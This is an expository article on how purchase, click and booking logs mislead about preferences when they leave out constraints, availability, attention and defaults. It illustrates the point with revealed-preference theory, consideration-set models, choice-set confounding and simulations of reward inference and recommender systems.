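# When Records of Past Choices Mislead About Preferences: Constraints, Availability, Defaults and Recommendations

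## What a record of past choices shows and leaves out

Shops, websites, banks and travel agencies keep logs of what people choose, such as purchases, clicks, bookings and ratings. Economists use these logs to estimate demand, and engineers who build recommender systems (software that picks which items to show a user) use them to guess what someone will like. Both usually want to know a person's preferences, meaning how that person would rank the options if all of them were available, affordable and noticed. But a log records only what the person did given the money and time they had, what was in stock and what was on the screen that day. Anyone who reads it as a list of tastes will attribute to taste some of what those circumstances caused.

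### Revealed preference

Economists call the inference from choice to preference "revealed preference", and their theory is fairly strict about when it holds. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Earlier theorists had begun with utility, a quantity inside the consumer's head, and worked out from it what she would buy. Samuelson turned this round, as Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, explains: he began with what she bought and inferred the preferences afterwards. The attraction was that anyone can observe a purchase and nobody can observe utility. (Economists never did agree on what exactly the observable content of their theory was, according to the historian of economics Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*.)

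The rule is that a consumer who picks one thing when she could have had another reveals a preference for the thing she picked. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write it in terms of budgets. Let p stand for the prices on the day, x for the basket of goods she bought and y for some other basket. Then x is "directly revealed preferred" to y if

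p · x ≥ p · y,

that is, if y would have cost no more than what she actually spent. Her purchase counts against y only because y was within her reach. Had y cost more than she could pay, buying x would fit any ranking of the two.

To apply the inequality, an analyst needs the prices of things the consumer did not buy. The analyst must also assume that everything the consumer could afford was available to buy and that she knew about it, neither of which a till receipt shows.

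Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is revealed preferred to y on one occasion, y should not be revealed preferred to x on another. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to chains of choices, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite set of purchases for consistency with some stable ranking. These tests are useful, but a person can pass them for reasons that have little to do with her preferences. If her village shop sells only one kind of bread, her bread purchases will always be consistent because she never chooses between two kinds.

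Philosophers disagree about inferring preferences from choices, even when all the options are known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest named Erna takes nothing when offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, but takes the apple when offered an apple, an orange or nothing. A host who remembered only the first dinner would conclude that Erna doesn't care for apples. Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Others hold that it is a state of mind, and point out that people have preferences about things they can never choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize. On either view, anyone reading a log of choices has to know what else was on offer, so the dispute matters less to them than it might seem.

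### What was on offer, and what the person saw

A choice set is the options a person could actually have chosen on one occasion. Sometimes an outsider can list them. Before the BART rail system opened, for example, commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area could drive or take the bus (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020, *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*). Listing the options is harder for housing, because only one house may be for sale at the address a buyer likes best, and once somebody takes it, no one else can choose it.

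The consideration set is the part of the choice set that the person noticed and weighed. A diner who orders from the first page of a twelve-page menu could have had any dish on the menu, but he weighed perhaps six. Much of the difference between the two sets comes from exposure, which is whether an option is shown to the person and how prominently. A jar of jam has more exposure at eye level than on the bottom shelf.

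A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. If an office printer prints one-sided by default, most of its one-sided pages don't show that anyone wanted them that way.

Confounding and selection bias can also make records of choices misleading. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the circumstances of a choice and the choice itself, so the association between them misstates how much the circumstances caused the choice. Suppose a grocer moves soup to the front of the shop on cold days. People also want more soup when it is cold, so a manager who compares the sales figures will attribute to the display sales that the weather caused. Selection bias is error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones. For example, if diners who loved or hated a restaurant write reviews and those who thought it was fine do not, the reviews misrepresent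 the opinions of diners as a whole.

Crawford and colleagues stress that not knowing the choice set is a different problem from confounding. An analyst who doesn't know which options each person faced will have trouble inferring preferences, even if the options were assigned at random. A complete list of the options would not remove confounding, which arises when people's tastes affect which options they face, as when a shop orders in a product for customers who keep asking for it.

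### Twenty orders of coffee

Suppose a grocery log shows 20 coffee orders by one customer, 18 of brand A and 2 of brand B. The brands cost the same, and whenever the shop has both, they sit side by side. B makes up only 10 percent of the orders, and most people glancing at the log would say the customer strongly prefers A.

The log doesn't show that the shop had B in stock for only 4 of the 20 orders. For the other 16, the customer could only buy A or go without, so those orders are no evidence of whether she prefers A or B. When both were available, she chose B in 2 of 4 orders, or 50 percent.

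Read strictly, those four orders break the weak axiom, because she chose A over B twice and B over A twice. (She may simply be indifferent.) Applied researchers therefore tend to treat choice as partly random and to estimate how likely each option is. In one common version, which Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, use, every option has a utility u, and the chance of picking A over B is

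1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Rearranging the formula gives the gap u(A) − u(B) as the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. The plain share gives odds of 18 to 2 and a gap of about 2.2, which implies that she would choose A nine times in ten with both brands on the shelf. The four purchases made when both were in stock give even odds and a gap of zero, so the apparent preference for A came entirely from the times B was out of stock.

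More orders would not help. If the shop keeps stocking B a fifth of the time, 20,000 orders will still give a plain share near 10 percent. Econometricians call such an estimate inconsistent, meaning that extra data does not bring it closer to the truth, and Crawford and colleagues report that ignoring differences in unrecorded choice sets generally makes estimates inconsistent. The mistake is to count B as an option when the shop did not stock it. Researchers make the same kind of mistake in ordinary work whenever they assume that every customer faced the same list, such as all products above some market share.

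The error in the plain share depends on how often the shop had B in stock. The list of purchases doesn't show this, and would be the same in each of the following cases. If the shop carried B for all 20 orders, 10 percent is the right figure. If it carried B for 10 of them, the share when available is 20 percent, and if it carried B for only 2, the share is 100 percent.

The 50 percent figure may also be unreliable because it comes from only four occasions, and those may be unusual. If B arrives on Saturdays, when she buys coffee for guests who like it, the day of the week confounds the comparison, and we can't tell from these purchases what she herself prefers on weekdays.

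### How circumstances get into the record

A purchase log nearly always stores the price paid, but it seldom stores the prices of the alternatives that day, and almost never what the buyer could afford, which may depend on whether they have just paid rent. Similarly, a hotel booking record has a field for the date of stay but none for how long the customer had to choose. Someone who books the hotel nearest the station at eleven at night may have had ten minutes to find a bed.

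A log of past choices records only what happened, so it can't distinguish an item the customer considered and rejected from one that was unavailable or that she never noticed. Items may be unavailable because a store has run out or the manufacturer doesn't sell them in that town, and they may go unnoticed because people stop searching when they find something good enough. Chen and colleagues, for example, use wine purchases from an online retailer and count a customer as preferring one category of wine to another if she bought the first and not the second during the period. This is reasonable if she looked at both, but if she never came across the second, it records a preference she didn't express. Chen and colleagues warn that such data risk "conflating exposure with taste" and build a statistical correction for it. Many people who use purchase histories apply the same rule without the correction.

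A database usually stores the final state of a setting, such as whether an order includes insurance. The entry is the same whether the customer read the options and picked one or accepted the default by pressing "continue" without looking. To distinguish the two, the firm would have to record which box it had ticked in advance and whether the customer touched it, and keep doing so each time it redesigned the page.

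**Rankings and recommendations.** On a shopping or video site, an algorithm decides what appears and in what order, and people can click only on what appears. If the log records clicks but not what the site displayed and in what order, an item clicked ten times in twenty showings looks the same as one clicked ten times in five thousand. The site also chooses what to display partly from the user's earlier clicks, so an item that gets an early lead is shown more, collects more clicks as a result, and then looks like a favourite in the log.

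### Predicting a repeat and inferring a preference

The coffee log can still be used to predict what the customer will order next week from the same shop, if B is still in stock a fifth of the time. The prediction from the log, A with 90 percent probability, is a good one. Four times in five, B will be out of stock and she will have to take A. When B is in stock, she will take A about half the time, so the total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The prediction works because it reflects both her taste and the shop's supply problem, and both will still be there next week.

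If the supplier fixes its deliveries, B will always be on the shelf, and the forecast of 10 percent from the log will be wrong. She will buy B about half the time if her four real choices were typical. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know her preference separately from the conditions under which she had been choosing.

Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction in 1947, when he criticized economists for gathering business-cycle statistics without a theory of what people were trying to do. In a passage reproduced on the economics blog Uneasy Money, he complained that they studied the economy like the eruptions of a volcano nobody could see into, and never discussed prediction "with or without structural change". Past eruptions are a fair guide to future ones as long as nothing changes inside the volcano.

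Even with a complete list of the options, a record of choices sometimes doesn't show why people chose as they did. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, describes two customers whose AI agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices this hotel is the best choice for both. The hotel's owner can use the record to predict the next booking, but not to decide whether to pay for soundproofing or a shuttle bus. More bookings under the same conditions may not help with that decision either.

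The harder question comes up often in software that acts for people. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a rapidly growing share of consumer purchases in which an AI agent searches, compares and pays for the buyer. Past choices are an obvious input for such an agent because people are bad at writing down what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an enormously long layover, which he hadn't thought to rule out. A record of his past flights might have prevented this.

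An agent that only reorders the usual coffee from the usual shop just has to predict that the customer will buy the same thing again. But people mostly want agents to do what they had no time or patience to do themselves. An agent can search fifty shops at midnight, which removes the limits of stock, time and attention that shaped the log. If it finds brand B at another shop and proposes to buy it, a safeguard that compares each proposal with past orders would give B a probability of 10 percent. The safeguard might well block the purchase as out of character, although the customer chose B half the time when she could. If the agent orders A to be safe, that order goes into the log as the nineteenth for A and counts as further evidence that she prefers it.

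*Choice via AI* (2026) models an assistant that may misinterpret the menu its user is choosing from. An agent working from a purchase history can make the same mistake about past choices by assuming the user chose from the whole catalogue. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), the researchers gave AI agents a tool for querying a user's past purchases and ratings, with instructions that suggest queries such as the user's average rating for each genre. That average covers only items the user rated, and a genre the user was never shown has no average. The design of Ellis and Huang's experiment avoided this problem. Their subjects chose between two lotteries shown together on screen, so the agent that later received those choices also knew what each person had turned down.

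## Theory: when choices cannot separate preference from circumstance

A stock list would have corrected the mistake about the coffee customer. Other gaps in a log are harder to fill, and economists have worked out fairly exactly which ones matter. They ask whether even unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single answer, which they call the question of identification. If it wouldn't, people with quite different preferences can leave identical logs of any length.

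### Budgets

Suppose a shopper has £24 a week for chicken and salmon. In the first week chicken costs £4 a portion and salmon £8, and she buys six portions of chicken. Two portions of each would also have cost £24, so by Samuelson's rule she liked the six chicken portions at least as much as that basket. Three portions of each would have cost £36, which she couldn't afford, so her purchase is consistent with her ranking that larger basket first or last.

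In the second week chicken falls to £3 and salmon to £5, and she spends her £24 on three portions of each. The previous week's basket of six portions of chicken would now have cost only £18, so she could have bought it again but chose not to. She prefers the mixed basket, and may have preferred it the week before too. An analyst who saw only the first receipt might have concluded that she doesn't like salmon.

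Her purchases changed completely, yet one stable ranking explains both. The usual test for this is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Write pᵗ for the prices on occasion t and xᵗ for the basket she bought. Crawford and Polisson (2016), in *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices*, define xᵗ as directly revealed preferred to another purchased basket xˢ if

pᵗ · xˢ ≤ pᵗ · xᵗ,

and as strictly directly revealed preferred if xˢ would have cost less than xᵗ, not just the same. If a chain of direct comparisons leads from xᵗ to xˢ, then xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ, without the "directly". The axiom requires that whenever xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ, xˢ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xᵗ. So if she has bought basket 1 when she could afford basket 2, and basket 2 when she could afford basket 3, she shouldn't buy basket 3 on a day when basket 1 is cheaper.

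The salmon shopper passes because the only available comparison ranks the second week's basket above the first's. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases passes exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. There are usually many such functions, and they can differ in how they rank any basket she could never afford. A poor household's log is therefore less informative than a rich one's, even if both households are perfectly consistent. At the same prices, someone spending £10 chooses from far fewer baskets than someone spending £100.

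### When the receipt omits a price

The first week's receipt would list the price of chicken but not of salmon, because she bought none. Without that price, an analyst can't tell whether two portions of each would have cost £24 or £60, so the purchase no longer shows that she preferred what she bought to a basket containing salmon. The second week's comparison still holds, because she bought both foods and the receipt lists both prices.

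Most prices are missing from real shopping data. Crawford and Polisson describe a typical member of the Kantar Worldpanel, a panel of British households who scan the food they bring home. This shopper bought 2,901 different products over 207 days, most of them only once. An analyst would want a price for each product on each day, or 600,507 prices in total, but 98.4 percent of them were missing.

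Crawford and Polisson's method works without data on whether a product the shopper didn't buy was too expensive or out of stock. In both cases, it assigns the product a price at which she would have chosen to buy none, then tests whether any set of such prices makes her purchases consistent.

Some tests still work. In one of their examples, a consumer buys five units of one good and two of another at prices of 5 and 4. She spends 33, although two units of the first good and five of the second would have cost only 30. On another occasion, when both prices are 4, she buys that cheaper basket for 28, although her original basket would also have cost 28. These choices violate the axiom. The price of a third good is missing on both occasions, but she bought none of it either time, so no value for the missing price could make her choices consistent.

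Missing prices weaken predictions more. In an example with three goods and five purchases, Crawford and Polisson could establish that a change in prices and income left the consumer better off, but by one standard measure the gain was worth anywhere from 1.65 to 9.05 in money. Filling in the missing prices from other shoppers' receipts can narrow such a range if those prices are right, but even a complete price list wouldn't show which products the consumer had noticed.

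### Unrecorded attention

Suppose a shop always stocks teas A and B at the same price, and a customer buys A on 80 percent of her visits. If she doesn't always notice both, the chance that she buys tea i is a sum over the consideration sets she might have had:

P(i) = Σ Q(C) × P(i | C).

Here Q(C) is the probability that she considers exactly the set C, P(i | C) is the probability that she picks i from that set, and the sum runs over every possible C. Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1977, as Crawford and colleagues recount.

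Suppose a shopper buys A on 80 percent of visits and B on the other 20 percent. She may prefer A, and notice only A on 30 percent of visits, only B on 20 percent and both on 50 percent. She then buys A on 30 + 50 = 80 percent of visits. But she may equally prefer B, and notice only A on 80 percent of visits, only B on 10 percent and both on 10 percent. Her purchases would be split the same way, and an analyst who inferred from them that she prefers A would be wrong.

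To get a single answer, researchers who follow Manski add a model of Q, for instance one in which advertising makes people more likely to notice a product. If the model is right and the data are rich enough, they can estimate both preferences and attention, then predict what would happen if a shop changed what its customers see. The sum over possible sets quickly becomes unwieldy, since 20 products form more than a million sets. Crawford and colleagues also point out that most of these methods assume exogeneity, meaning that the sets people end up with don't depend on tastes the researcher can't observe.

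### What changing the shelf can reveal

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, asked how much an analyst can learn from one person's choices across many different choice sets, under a weaker assumption about attention. The table below restates one of their examples with breakfast cereals. The first two columns show what the analyst sees, and the other two give rival explanations. In one, the shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then cornflakes. In the other, she likes muesli best, then cornflakes, then granola.

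| On the shelf | She buys | What she notices, if she likes granola best | What she notices, if she likes muesli best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muesli, cornflakes, granola | Muesli | Muesli, cornflakes | All three |
| Muesli, cornflakes | Muesli | Both | Both |
| Cornflakes, granola | Cornflakes | Cornflakes | Both |
| Muesli, granola | Granola | Both | Granola |

One explanation is that she likes granola best but overlooks it whenever cornflakes are on the shelf, perhaps because their boxes are large. Another is that she likes muesli best but overlooks it only when granola is the sole alternative. Both explanations fit all four choices, so we cannot tell from them whether granola is her favourite or her least favourite.

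Both explanations imply that she prefers muesli to cornflakes, and Masatlioglu and colleagues show why they must. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. She buys muesli when all three cereals are on the shelf but switches to granola when the cornflakes are removed. Her attention must have changed, so she must have noticed the cornflakes and still chosen muesli. In general, if removing an unchosen option changes her choice, she prefers her original choice to the removed option. They prove that, under their assumption, this rule and the chains of preferences it forms give everything such data can reveal about her preferences.

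The assumption is reasonable for someone who reads only the first page of search results, since deleting an item from page five doesn't change page one. It is less reasonable for a crowded shelf, where removing an unnoticed jar may make the jar behind it easier to see.

The rule can also overturn a conclusion that looks obvious. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a customer who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The shop puts products y and z there whenever it has them, and x is too bulky to share an aisle with y. She therefore never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when the shop has only x and y. A cautious analyst might well infer that she prefers y. But when the shop has x, y, z and a fourth product t, she buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x instead. By the rule, this change shows that she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, t takes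 its place beside x and she switches to t, which shows that she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

The rule works only on people whose choices look erratic. If someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom, removing an option she didn't choose never changes what she picks, so the analyst learns nothing about her preferences from the rule. She may weigh every option and follow a steady ranking, or she may notice only the option she chooses. Ordinary revealed preference avoids this problem by assuming that she notices every option. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that without any assumption about attention, any choices are compatible with any preference.

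### Choices that vary from visit to visit

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, get a complete answer by assuming more. In their model a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and picks the best option she has noticed. The probability that she picks a from the choice set A is then

p(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)),

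where the product runs over every option b in A that she ranks above a. In words, she has to notice a and miss everything better. If she notices nothing, she leaves empty-handed.

Suppose a shopper prefers brand A to brand B but notices A on only 30 percent of visits and B on 90 percent, independently of each other. She buys A on 30 percent of visits, B on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent, and nothing on the other 7 percent. She buys B about twice as often as A, although she chooses A every time she notices both.

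An analyst can discover which brand the shopper prefers by comparing days when both are in stock with days when one is missing. Without B, she still buys A on 30 percent of visits, because she never bought B when she would otherwise have bought A. Without A, she buys B on 90 percent of visits, up from 63 percent when both are in stock. An option's sales rise only when the shop removes something she likes better, so she must prefer A to B.

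The visits on which she buys nothing reveal how much attention she pays. Write w(A, B) for the share of such visits when the shop has only A and B. She leaves empty-handed only if she misses both, so w(A, B) = (1 − γ(A)) × (1 − γ(B)). If there is a third brand C, which she notices half the time, the same reasoning gives

γ(A) = 1 − √( w(A, B) × w(A, C) / w(B, C) ) = 1 − √( 0.07 × 0.35 / 0.05 ) = 0.3.

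Manzini and Mariotti prove that only one ranking and one set of attention probabilities fit data that cover every possible choice set. This result is hard to apply in practice because a till doesn't record people who leave without buying anything. An online shop might, if it logs visits as well as orders.

The result also requires that attention to a brand stay the same whatever else is on the shelf. An earlier working paper of the same title, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), shows that if attention can instead vary freely with the choice set, the model fits any data.

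### When tastes affect the options

All of these difficulties come from not knowing what a person could buy or what she noticed. Confounding by taste remains even when a log lists every option each person had. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show how this confounding distorts estimates of what people prefer on average.

Take some choice set C and an option i in it. An analyst can observe the share of people facing C who chose i. What she usually wants is the share who would choose i if everyone faced C. Let P(i | a, C) be the probability that person a picks i from C. Then

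observed share = Σ P(i | a, C) × P(a | C),

true average = Σ P(i | a, C) × P(a),

with both sums running over people. The two differ only in their weights. The observed share gives more weight to the kinds of people who tend to face C, and the true average weights everyone as they occur in the population.

Tomlinson and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to make the observed share equal the true average:

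- **Choice sets don't depend on the person:** P(C | a) = P(C). The people who face C are then a fair sample of everyone.
- **Preferences don't depend on the person:** P(i | a, C) = P(i | C). It then makes no difference who faced C.

If both conditions fail, the two numbers can differ. Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice set confounding. A recommender system that works as intended violates the first condition, and it would have no purpose if the second held.

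In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog with probability 1/4, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog with probability 3/4. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Cat people see only a cat and a dog three-quarters of the time, and see a fish as well the rest of the time. Dog people see only a cat and a dog a quarter of the time, and all three animals the rest of the time.

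If 1,600 people face this choice, 400 are cat people and 1,200 are dog people. Of these, 300 cat people and 300 dog people are offered only a cat and a dog, and 75 + 225 = 300 of them choose the dog, an observed share of 1/2. The other 100 cat people and 900 dog people are also offered a fish, and 25 + 675 = 700 of them choose the dog, an observed share of 7/10. If everyone had faced the same choice set, 100 + 900 = 1,000 of the 1,600 would have chosen the dog, so the true average is 5/8 with or without the fish.

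In the log, adding a fish appears to raise the share choosing dogs from 50 to 70 percent. If a pet shop believed this and displayed fish beside its dogs, it wouldn't sell any more dogs.

### Any pattern at all

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if choice sets can depend on preferences, a population of rational choosers can generate any pattern of choice probabilities. The distortions are therefore not limited to certain kinds that an analyst could learn to recognize. "Rational" here means that each person attaches a fixed utility to each option, whatever else is on offer, and picks the option with the highest utility after some random variation, as in the coffee formula.

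We can reproduce any pattern of choices by assuming a different type of person for each choice set. Suppose 90 percent of people choose tea when the options are tea and coffee, but only 10 percent do when cocoa is also available. The first type only ever faces tea and coffee, and likes tea enough to choose it nine times in ten. The second only ever faces all three drinks, and likes tea only enough to choose it one time in ten. Each type has ordinary, stable preferences, and together they reproduce the pattern exactly. The same construction works for any number of options. Because each type faces only one choice set, we cannot observe any type choosing inconsistently across choice sets.

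This population is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how large the distortion is in any real log, though Tomlinson and colleagues did find signs of confounding in surveys of San Francisco travellers. But the theorem does show that analysts can't always rely on a test that works when choice sets are unrelated to tastes. In that case, adding an option can't make rational people more likely to choose one of the others, however varied their tastes. A rise like the one for dogs would then be evidence of a context effect, in which the options on offer change how much people like each of them.

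Context effects do exist. In the compromise effect, for example, people find a medium-priced wine more appealing when the list also includes a more expensive one. But we can't tell whether a given pattern is a context effect or choice set confounding from a log of options and choices with no information about the choosers, because, by the theorem, a population with stable preferences could have produced the same data.

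The two explanations can even share an equation. In one model of context effects, the utility of a dog is a sum of terms, one for each other animal on offer, and the term for the fish measures how much its presence adds to the dog's appeal. Tomlinson and colleagues derive an equivalent model by assuming that nobody's tastes respond to the choice set and using the choice set as a clue to who is choosing. The term for the fish then measures how much more dogs tend to appeal to people who are offered a fish.

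As long as the shop keeps offering fish mainly to dog people, both readings predict sales equally well. If the shop offers a fish to everyone, a model that treats the effect as real will predict that 70 percent choose a dog, but only 62.5 percent will.

### Other data and other assumptions

Each of these results shows that a particular kind of data, under particular assumptions, is consistent with more than one answer about preferences, not that preferences are unknowable. The theorem about choice probabilities applies to a log of options and choices whose entries can't be linked to one another. If the pet shop could follow the same buyers through both choice sets, it would see that dog people choose dogs three times in four whether or not a fish is offered. If it decided at random who was offered a fish, choice sets wouldn't depend on the person, and the observed shares would be right on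 average even if the shop knew nothing about its customers. Information about the choosers can also help, if it captures what links their tastes to the options they were offered.

Sometimes a modest assumption narrows down people's preferences without identifying them exactly. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) assume only that each person chose from at least some minimum number of options. Suppose there are five insurance policies and everyone considers at least four. Each person then misses at most one, so they choose their first or second favourite. If everyone considers at least two, the analyst can conclude only that nobody chose their least favourite. If an unknown number of people may have had only one option, the analyst can infer nothing about preferences from the choices. Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to people's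 choices of deductible (the amount a customer pays before the insurer pays anything) for car collision insurance. They found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the data, provided that more than three in four households had chosen from a restricted set.

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) makes stronger assumptions to get a single answer instead of a range. It uses differences in price between households that are unrelated to how cautious each household is. It also assumes that if one person prefers a safer policy to a riskier one, everyone more cautious does too. The way choices change with price then reveals how cautious households are, even without a record of which policies they considered. Applying one such model to car and home insurance deductibles, the paper finds that households were strongly risk averse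 on average, but considered policies with less cover more often than those with more.

So one analysis explains people's deductibles by weak risk aversion, while the other explains them by strong risk aversion and too little attention to the safer policies. The data differed somewhat because the 2019 analysis included home insurance, so the assumptions may not account for the whole gap. But the two analyses have quite different implications for an insurer deciding whether to show its customers the safer policies more prominently.

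## Simulations of learners that assume the wrong options

Nobody can check which account of the insurance customers is right, because nobody knows how cautious they were. In a simulation, the researcher writes the preferences into the program that makes the choices, so she can have a second program infer them from those choices and measure its error exactly. That error still depends on how she makes her simulated people behave, so the figure doesn't apply to a real shop.

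### Inferring what someone values

Robotics researchers call the second program's task "reward inference." A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person, much like utility. The robot observes something a person did and treats it as her attempt, with some random error, to choose the best of a set of things she could have done.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the usual formula. Let θ stand for one possible description of what she values, r(c, θ) for the reward of option c under that description, and C for the set the robot assumes she chose from. The probability that she picks c is then

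P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′, θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At zero she chooses at random, and at high values she almost never picks anything else. With two options and β = 1, this is the coffee formula. The robot then updates the probability of each description by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ).

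A description becomes more probable if it made her choice more likely than the other descriptions did. The sum includes the options she passed over, so the robot has to assume what they were.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the danger with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it.

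Suppose the robot has two descriptions to choose between. A thrifty shopper gets a reward of 3 from the plain packet and 1 from the flashy one, and a shopper who likes packaging gets 1 and 3. Let β be 1, and let the robot start out 80 percent sure that she is thrifty, which she is. If it knows that she noticed only one packet, her purchase has a probability of 1 under both descriptions, and the robot stays at 80 percent. If it assumes that she weighed both packets, a thrifty shopper would have bought the flashy one with probability 0.12, and the other kind of shopper with probability 0.88. The probability that she is thrifty falls to

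(0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88) = 0.35.

One packet that she never saw reversed the robot's conclusion. If she makes the same purchase next week, the probability falls to 7 percent. Models of how people travel have the same weakness. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer tastes from people's routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of constraints the model leaves out.

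### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by how the set of options the robot assumes differs from the person's real set, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They left out cases in which the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because that choice would prove the assumption wrong.

The simulations tested each kind of error on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of them containing lava. The true reward depended on touching lava, reaching a goal in the far corner and the time spent on the grid. A simulated person picked her best route from a randomly drawn set. The robot inferred her reward from that route twice, once using her real set and once using a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. Regret is how much worse the plan from the wrong set was, judged by the true reward, so it is negative if that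 plan happened to be better. Six pairs of sets on each of the four grids gave 24 runs for each kind of error.

| The robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

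The median regret was zero for all five, so a wrong set usually did no harm. The mean of 2.059 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 runs of its kind. A wrong set can therefore cause large regret, but 24 runs are too few to estimate the average reliably.

To see how a disaster happens, suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less of it. If the set of routes the robot assumes she had includes the one she rejected, comparing the two gives it evidence that she dislikes lava. In one such example, the robot correctly inferred this, but it also wrongly inferred that she liked spending time on the grid, because its set contained shorter routes with just as much lava. If the set instead leaves out the route she rejected and contains only shorter routes with less lava, her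 route is the longest and has the most lava. The robot then infers that she wanted lava and delay, the opposite of the truth.

The regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove that errors of this sort cancel on average under certain conditions. Suppose the person would take the same route from set X as from set Y. The robot then sees the same route whether she has X and it assumes Y, or she has Y and it assumes X. The plan based on her true set in one case is the plan based on the assumed set in the other, so the two regrets have the same size and opposite signs. When both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

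Shopping logs are unlikely to meet these conditions. The coffee customer would have bought B more often if the shop had stocked it, so her choices depended on the set of available options. The errors also tend to be in one direction, because an analyst who assumes that every customer saw the whole catalogue adds options and never omits any.

### Assuming a larger set

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt. In their simulations, adding options to the assumed set helped slightly when the person could choose the best option, and a larger set is more likely to include the options she rejected.

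The advice fails in the peanut example. The shopper noticed only the flashy packet, so she didn't reject the other one. A thrifty shopper would consider the flashy packet the worse of the two, but a robot that assumes the larger set infers that she prefers it.

Enlarging the set further may help or hurt. Suppose the robot also assumes that she saw a third packet, even flashier and more expensive, worth −1 to a thrifty shopper and 5 to one who likes packaging. Her purchase is then equally likely whether she is thrifty or likes packaging, and the probability that she is thrifty returns to 80 percent. If the robot instead adds two more packets just like the plain one, that probability falls to 20 percent. The result depends on which products the shop happens to sell, even though that has nothing to do with what she noticed.

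Freedman and colleagues also ran one test in which the simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed a larger set of options, including a route that avoided the lava altogether and never reached the goal. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for the same kind of error with randomly drawn sets. The test used a single grid, but it may be more realistic than the random ones because people's blind spots are rarely random.

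### Unequal exposure

A website that logs what it displays doesn't have to guess which options its users had. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, simulated 500 users who repeatedly chose one of four items displayed from a catalogue of 500. They gave the models a full record of each display, then tested whether showing some items more often than others still distorted the models' estimates of users' preferences.

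In one test, 25 items appeared almost twice as often in one version of the data as in the other. In a second test, 25 items appeared only beside popular alternatives in one version and only beside unpopular ones in the other. The users' preferences were the same throughout, so a model should have ranked the 25 items as high in one version as in the other.

Extra exposure moved the items by less than one place on average with every model. Competition had a larger effect. With the softmax model, it moved them by 1.3 places when the simulated users chose as the model's formula assumes, and by 6.4 places when the random part of their choices followed a different distribution. With a model that learned this distribution from the data, the shift was at most 1.6 places. These shifts are small in a catalogue of 500, but the conditions were favourable, with hundreds of choices per user and every display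 on record.

Krause and Oosterhuis also tried a cruder model, which ignored the displays and counted random catalogue items as rejected. When the simulated site displayed items at random, this model's ranking still scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A wrong assumption about the options does little damage to a ranking if every item has had the same chance of being displayed.

### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

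Real recommenders don't give every item the same chance of being shown. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system recommends dramas to both at first, both rate them highly, so it keeps recommending dramas. Their logs then look alike, and the system never gets data showing that one also likes horror and the other science fiction.

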